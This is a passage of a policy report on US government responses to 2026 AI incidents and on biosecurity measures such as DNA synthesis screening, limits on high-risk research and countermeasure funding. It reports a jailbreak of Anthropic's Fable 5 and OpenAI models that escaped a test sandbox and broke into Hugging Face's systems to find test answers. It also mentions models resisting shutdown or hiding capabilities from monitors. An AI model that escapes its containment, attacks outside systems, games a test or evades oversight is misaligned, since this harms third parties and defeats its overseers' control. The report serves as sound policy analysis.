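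These cases are too few to prove any of this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only six rows, two of them from the same attack. Scholars also tend to write about famous disasters, and once they know the outcome, they can easily find conditions that fit it. Research on Kingdon's theory has the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge complaints that researchers define its main terms inconsistently. Birkland now calls his own original account "rather mechanistic".

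The most useful evidence comes from comparing proposals after the same attack, because the deaths, the fear and the president were the same for all of them. After the anthrax letters, pathogen registration became law in eight months and Project BioShield in less than three years, while the verification protocol made no progress. The proposals differed mainly in what they required and from whom. The conditions are therefore more useful for predicting which proposals would succeed after an AI-assisted attack than for predicting how strongly the government would react overall.

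## How has the US government reacted to AI alarms so far?

The US government faced two serious AI alarms in the summer of 2026. In June, officials feared that foreign intelligence services would use Anthropic's newest models for hacking, and a Commerce Department order led the company to switch the models off worldwide. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers without being told to. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government shut such systems down. Both alarms concerned computers rather than disease, and nobody died. But they involved the officials and companies that would have to respond if an AI-assisted biological attack happened soon, so they are better evidence of current habits than anything from 2001.

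### Early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

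Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws before attackers found them. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but no law required it to hold the model back or to warn anyone.

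### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted defenders. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

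Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

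Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought that Amazon had raised a real problem and that Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

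Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government shut down a widely used product over a minor flaw three days after approving it.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised the government, including early access to its most capable models and their safeguards,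 prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI received no such letter, but it agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI described this as a short-term step and complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

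### How an export law stopped a chatbot

No statute required a company to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports without first writing a general rule. Anthropic's letter took effect on arrival. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

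The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or trained parameters, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought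 it had none. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter of 18 June, questioned the new use of the law. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so the courts had little time to rule on them.

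After the anthrax letters, Congress passed new statutes that built on an existing law. In 2026, a cabinet secretary instead stretched an old law on his own. His letter took effect so quickly because Anthropic's models were hosted, so the company could switch them off.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI ten days before the letter to Anthropic. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, according to press reports cited by TechTarget. The final order allowed up to 30 days.

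The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use the test results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it before outside partners received it, and help choose which partners got it early.

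Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. That provision did not protect Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's powers came from export law and the order did not change them.

The order is about cyberattacks and does not mention biology, so a model that was unusually dangerous in the hands of a virologist but mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the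 order as too weak.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the AI framework at the beginning of August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August, but refused to publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) replied that just because the framework was unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

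Most of what is public comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and exempts open-weight models. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so it is unclear whether biological danger counts. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, during which the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

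Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since details of what they measure could help a company train a model to pass them or show an enemy where to look. The case for hiding which companies take part, or what happens when a model does badly, seems weaker. Secrecy may also make the scheme less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about. Officials had already told CAISI, which used to publish its findings, to pause its reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

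On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, although Congress has passed no law allowing this. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

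The evidence for that description comes mainly from June. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks after a dispute with the government, and OpenAI delayed the full release of its own when officials asked. An AI company that also sells to federal agencies would have another reason to cooperate. But nobody has reported a penalty for refusing a review, many smaller developers are outside the scheme, and the order gives the government time to examine a model but no right to veto it.

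For the few largest companies, "licensing" is nearly accurate, because they could legally refuse a review but would take a serious commercial risk if they did. The arrangement is worse for them than a formal licence in one respect, because an ordinary licensing law would have published criteria and a way to appeal, and Anthropic had neither on 12 June. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

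### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It ran the test in an isolated environment and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The models got out of that environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there.

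OpenAI (2026) believes that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to solve it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security staff separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. It shut down the prototype and brought in METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous AI behaviour, to assess what had happened.

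This was misalignment, though the models did not turn on people for reasons of their own. OpenAI had told them to hack and had removed some of the restraints that its customers' versions have. But nobody had told them to attack a real company, and the isolation meant to make the test safe had failed. A day earlier, OpenAI had described another incident, in which a different unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted material to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

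The White House reacted mildly. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, an official said in a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The government had responded much more strongly to the Fable 5 case in June, even though the public record of that case contains only a demonstration, while these models had broken into a real company's systems. There are some innocent reasons for the difference. Hugging Face had stopped the attack by the time of the announcement, OpenAI had cooperated and shut down the prototype, and export law is poorly suited to a case in which no foreigner is trying to get the model. Two cases are also too few to establish that officials care more about misuse.

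### The kill-switch bill

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and preserve the records.

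The bill covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million worth of computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to The Next Web, the government could step in if a model resisted being shut down, hid a capability from its monitors, killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company without a working shutdown switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

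*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists advocacy groups as the bill's supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, but no AI companies. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. They also cite the Fable 5 case, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and say their bill addresses the problems behind that case and another incident.

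That claim is doubtful for the OpenAI incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the models reached the internet, but the sponsors could have settled this in the bill's text. The bill fits the Fable 5 case better because it would clearly empower the government to shut down a model on the market.

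The government also might not be able to use the bill after an AI-assisted biological attack. The bill refers to a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions has arguably done what it was built to do, even if its safeguards should have stopped it. If ten people died, lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the model or the terrorist caused the deaths.

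In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. If the bill doesn't pass by January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the House majority. By then it will be competing with several broader bills on frontier AI that members have proposed.

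### Speed and staying power

| Reaction | How soon | Tool | Who was affected | What remained by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos | Presidential order and voluntary reviews | Developers of the most capable closed models | The order and an unpublished framework |
| Letter to Anthropic | Three days after the release of Fable 5 | Export controls | One company and all users of two models | Controls withdrawn after 18 days, with Anthropic's promises still in place |
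| Request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 | Before general release | Informal request | One company and its customers | A precedent for staged releases |
| White House response to the Hugging Face break-in | Within days | Briefing and monitoring | Nobody directly | No new rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Proposed statute | The largest developers | A bill in committee |

The executive branch acted within days when it could direct a single company, but took about two months to write rules for several. Congress wrote a bill very quickly but had not passed it four months later. In 2001, by comparison, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act less than six weeks after the first anthrax letters were mailed. The obvious difference is that people had died in 2001, and an attack with victims would put far more pressure on Congress than a break-in at a software company.

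The quick measures were also the easiest to undo. Lutnick ended the controls on Anthropic with a post on X, and a later president could revoke the executive order just as Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order. The cooperation that the June crisis produced has lasted longest. Anthropic now gives officials early access to its models, and the largest companies have a strong reason to do the same.

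### A biological Mythos

SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology troubleshooting test, expects a similar "Bio Mythos" moment in biology, when a model gains dangerous biological capabilities and the government has no settled way to respond. In its view, early access to Mythos was an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When officials had to decide for themselves what to do about Fable 5, they relied on private conversations and a sudden order.

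SecureBio thinks that improvising in this way would be more dangerous in biology because the danger is harder to measure. Testers can watch a model find a software flaw and write code to exploit it, but when a model gives advice on biology, somebody still has to get materials and make the advice work in a laboratory. The danger from this help is therefore likely to increase gradually, with no obvious point at which officials should step in. Scores on SecureBio's index, which combines several biological tests, have risen with successive generations of models. But as a commenter on SecureBio's essay pointed out, a higher score doesn't prove that a novice with the model would be more dangerous in a real laboratory.

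In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic could check the government's concern within two weeks by giving the same task to other models and comparing the results. Settling a similar dispute about biology might require a laboratory trial with people, like Active Site's, and researchers could not safely let untrained volunteers practise on a dangerous virus. Officials who had to decide in an afternoon would have to guess because no such trial could be finished in time.

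SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and fix any problems found. It also wants standard tests, so that results from different models can be compared, and a national system that would by default restrict advanced biological capabilities to users with verified identities. SecureBio designs such tests, so it would probably benefit from the first two proposals.

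Fast, informal action arguably worked well enough in 2026. Defenders found thousands of flaws before comparable models were widely available. When a doubt arose about Fable 5, the government had the model taken offline the same day, the company improved its safeguards, and the public regained access in under three weeks. A formal licensing agency might have taken longer to act and to reverse its decision, and rules written in early 2026 could have been out of date by the autumn. Even the secret framework lets officials look at new models, which they had no general right to do before.

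This case is strongest when the model is hosted and its developer cooperates, but the disruption caused by the June order weakens it. The order took a security tool away from defenders in allied countries, and the company couldn't tell them when access would return. A similar order after a biological attack might cut off researchers using the model to study the outbreak or design a treatment.

Early access for defenders would also achieve less in biology. A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen has to be developed, tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. Vaccine developers would therefore need far more than the few weeks' warning that was useful to the maintainers of web browsers.

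## Which biosecurity measures and budgets would an attack push forward?

After an AI-assisted attack, Congress and the White House would probably turn first to existing proposals, as Congress did in 2002 when it made laboratories register dangerous pathogens. In December 2026, the proposal most ready to use is a law that would make every company selling made-to-order DNA check its orders and customers. Limits on risky experiments already apply to scientists with federal grants, and supporters of those limits would want to extend them to everyone else. Money would move fastest through agencies that already have contracts with drug companies or send grants to the states.

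### How synthesis screening works

DNA and RNA, known as nucleic acids, are chains of units called nucleotides, whose sequence carries genetic instructions. A biologist who needs a particular sequence can order it online from a supplier or make it in the laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. Synthesis screening is meant to keep anyone from getting the genes of a dangerous virus or toxin in either way.

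When a customer places an order, software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Harmless microbes share many genes with their dangerous relatives, so a match may not indicate a threat. Under the federal framework of 2024, suppliers could exempt sequences that matched the database but posed no known risk, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

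The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for them. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The check should catch customers like Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria in 1995 using a fake letterhead and his home address. If the supplier can't settle its doubts, it refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

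The supplier keeps records of who orders which sequences, so after an attack the FBI could ask who had ordered the relevant ones. In the 2001 anthrax investigation, the FBI had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacteria.

Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that an attacker might not need a sample of a virus to make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

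### The White House policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish a list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

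An Adherent Supplier must put every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2024 framework set the threshold at 200 and would have lowered it to 50 in October 2026. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Analysts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, assess the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They think the main improvement is that somebody will now test the screening. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and stage mock attacks on screeners and suppliers to see what they miss.

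The rules for benchtop machines are stricter too. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. One person's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their scientists buy. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against people who defraud it.

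The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. If an attack came before then, the White House could shorten the timetable with a signature, but NIST would still have to write the standards and test the screeners. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of a report in *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

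Endy still calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agrees that the policy will make DNA harder to misuse. But Esvelt finds some key wording vague and worries about the workload for universities' biosafety officers. Both he and NTI see a large gap in the policy, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with some federally funded customers may find it easiest to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

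### Two bills to cover everyone else

Congress could close this gap by regulating suppliers directly. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, it would require all providers that sell to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and adversarial tests of their systems. The bill also calls for a review of all the government's biosecurity powers, aimed at simplifying them. Members of Congress had already written narrower bills, including one that would have NIST develop technical standards.

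The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has sponsors from both parties. NTI sees strengths in each bill and wants the sponsors to merge the two early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Its preferred version would cover resellers and manufacturers of benchtop machines as well as DNA companies, and apply to their foreign customers too. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screeners against sequences designed with AI, because new sequences would not appear in a database of known threats.

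| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | Law that NTI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Federally funded researchers | Federally funded researchers | All buyers |
| Who vouches for the screening | Mostly the suppliers | NIST | NIST, under Commerce Department rules |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs | Screening and customer checks for all manufacturers |
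| Who can undo it | Any later administration | Any later administration | Only Congress |

Screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. On 3 June 2026, advocates published an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen orders and keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise the letter. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as Nobel laureates, security officials from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. In *Open Letter*, the trade magazine GEN, which published the text, described screening as a rare point of consensus.

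The AI executives may well be sincere, but supporting the checks asks little of their own companies, because DNA suppliers would carry them out. Americans might also be less inclined to restrict chatbots if they felt safe about DNA orders. The large DNA companies have a commercial motive too, because they already pay for screening and a universal rule would make their cheaper rivals pay for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks of this approach.

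Gridlock is the more immediate problem and the one an attack would be most likely to remove. The text of a universal screening law already exists, the affected industry mostly wants it, and hardly anyone would campaign against it. Of the measures in this section, it has the best chance of passing within months of an attack. It might pass even if the attacker had never ordered any DNA, because members of Congress would want to vote for something and this bill would be ready.

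An American law could also have effects abroad. Hopkins notes that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures, and thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Spreading screening this way would be much quicker than negotiating a treaty.

### Limits on dangerous experiments

NSTM-6 came out of Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order gave officials 90 days to revise the screening framework, and they finished fifteen months late. The order's better-known part covered "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. It ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and told agencies to suspend it elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. Two days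 later, the National Institutes of Health stopped considering new grants for research that met the definition, according to Reason (2025).

The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due in September 2025, but the White House released it only on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

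The government can still fund a project that only might lead to one of these outcomes, but an independent body must review it first, within 90 days where practicable. Scientists who stray into banned work must stop immediately and tell their funders within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they may lose federal funding for up to five years.

Earlier rules depended on a list of pathogens, whereas the new policy depends on what the research might lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This avoids the weakness of the old select-agent list, which treated smallpox and a disease of grass alike, but it also leaves more to judgement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees it as an attempt to chill all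 research on infectious disease. Both spoke to reporters for an article that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

According to the same article, 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infection, but it would make a poor weapon because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the suspension lasts until they do and the review body is in place.

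AI is a minor part of the policy. People may use software to design a new biological agent unless a country or organisation of concern is involved, and the restrictions begin when a project includes plans to make the agent. A group of officials will monitor the combination of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. After an attack with a new, AI-designed pathogen, officials would face pressure to restrict the design work as well.

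They would also want to cover privately funded laboratories, which requires an act of Congress, according to the policy. For now, universities that take federal money must report any high-risk research that others fund, and everyone else is only encouraged to comply. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has a bill to put an independent board in charge of federal funding for high-risk research, so part of the legislation is already drafted.

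New limits would be relevant if the attacker had copied a published experiment or worked in a laboratory that did such research. If the attacker had used a natural microbe or a plant toxin, the limits would not address the method and might slow down the scientists trying to help. The delay need not be long, because the policy allows faster reviews in a declared emergency and exempts the development of essential medical products. But the scientists whose work is closest to what the policy restricts are often the ones who know most about the pathogens an attacker would choose.

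### Where emergency money could go

The United States already spends a good deal on medical countermeasures. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave $825 million to Project BioShield, $980 million to the Strategic National Stockpile and about $1 billion to BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop countermeasures. A stopgap law kept funding close to those levels in 2025.

BARDA's spending priorities have changed more than its total budget. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that older approaches are safer. Most vaccine specialists disagreed. mRNA is attractive for biodefense mainly because a company can design a vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. The cancelled projects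 mainly targeted respiratory viruses, which are among the agents against which a fast vaccine would be most useful.

In August 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that fear of AI was leading the administration to revive biosecurity work it had earlier cut. An attack would therefore speed up a reversal that has already begun.

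BARDA could put a large sum to use quickly because it has contract staff, existing agreements with manufacturers and experience of emergencies. In March 2020 a single Covid-19 relief act gave it at least $3.5 billion, more than three times its present annual budget. After an attack with anthrax or smallpox, officials could reorder existing products within days. After an attack with an unfamiliar pathogen, they would face the same shortage of products to buy that BioShield had in its early years. They could pay for development at once, but they would have nothing to stockpile until it succeeded.

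Preparedness grants could again get money to the states quickly, as they did in 2002. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs one programme for health departments, and the Department of Health and Human Services runs another for hospitals. Such grants are easy to cut, as the years after 2001 showed, and the administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the hospital programme. A one-off emergency payment would let a hospital buy equipment, but hospitals hesitate to hire nurses with money that may run out in two years.

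A small sum might do the most good at NIST. Its role in NSTM-6 mostly requires skilled staff, and the whole policy depends on that role. But a few million dollars for writing standards would seem minor next to a billion for vaccines, and a Congress in a hurry could easily overlook it.

Plans for larger programmes are also available. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, has about twenty pages of findings and recommendations and some fifteen pages on legislative proposals. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and another contributor, Ashish Jha, ran the White House response to Covid-19, so they know how an emergency request reaches Congress. The Trump White House may prefer plans from its own side, but Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January.

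Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that a country gives an enemy less reason to attack if it can spot an outbreak early, identify the attacker and recover quickly. In their view, existing monitoring systems failed the test of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they favour systems that run continuously. Unlike the BioWatch air samplers, a network that sequences genetic material from sewage or hospital patients also detects ordinary epidemics, so it is useful even in years without an attack.

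Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, gets its own chapter, and the long, inconclusive anthrax investigation suggests that it deserves one. But most of the new money would probably go to medical countermeasures again, because vaccines are easier to explain to a frightened public and, unlike forensic laboratories, have a large industry to lobby for them.

### Biology or AI?

Many biosecurity specialists argue that the government should focus on the physical steps of an attack and leave AI models largely alone. Written instructions harm nobody until someone obtains materials and does laboratory work. Checks on materials apply whether that person learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctoral program, and they also work against users of open-weight models. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than copies of AI models. Checking customers delays honest biologists only slightly, while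 an overly restrictive chatbot may refuse to help thousands of students and doctors.

This is a strong case for screening DNA orders first, but a weaker one for relying on screening alone. An attacker who used ricin or natural anthrax would not need to order DNA. Gronvall observes that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but "only one of many tools", as 王 renders it, and would put more into vaccines and hospitals, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

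Some of the leading supporters of screening share this concern. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds the work, wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But its staff warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of new laboratory techniques, and that AI agents may leave many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. They are starting a programme on other physical checkpoints, such as contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. They know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

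The usual reply is that safety needs several layers, which is why many specialists want both safeguards on AI models and DNA screening. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer stops eight of every ten would-be attackers who reach it. Four in a hundred would get through both, compared with twenty in a hundred if there were only one layer.

The best-known attempt to quantify this is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. It asked them for the probability that, in a given year, human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It then asked how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities, and again if governments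 and companies adopted safeguards.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate for one year | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3% | about 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% | about 14% |
| The same, with mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% | about 4% |

The safeguards on AI models in the last row were keeping the most capable models proprietary and protecting them better against jailbreaks. The median expert thought that using both kinds of measure together would remove nearly all of the added risk.

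Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so when SecureBio tested it in the spring of 2025, so by the experts' own reckoning the higher figure has applied for more than a year and a half. But people who misjudged the speed of AI by five years or more may also have misjudged its effect on risk, in either direction. There is no record of such epidemics to check an estimate of 0.3% against, and the survey came before Active Site's trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. The numbers are more useful for comparing situations than for measuring the danger.

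The survey supports the argument for layers, but the multiplication in the invented example works only if people who get past one safeguard are no more likely than others to get past the next. A trained virologist at a respectable institute needs less help from a chatbot and also passes a customer check easily. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have had no trouble with either safeguard. Against someone like that, the useful layers are the supervision of laboratory staff and the vaccines, tests and hospital beds that limit the harm once an attack begins.

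## What could the government do about open-weight models after an attack?

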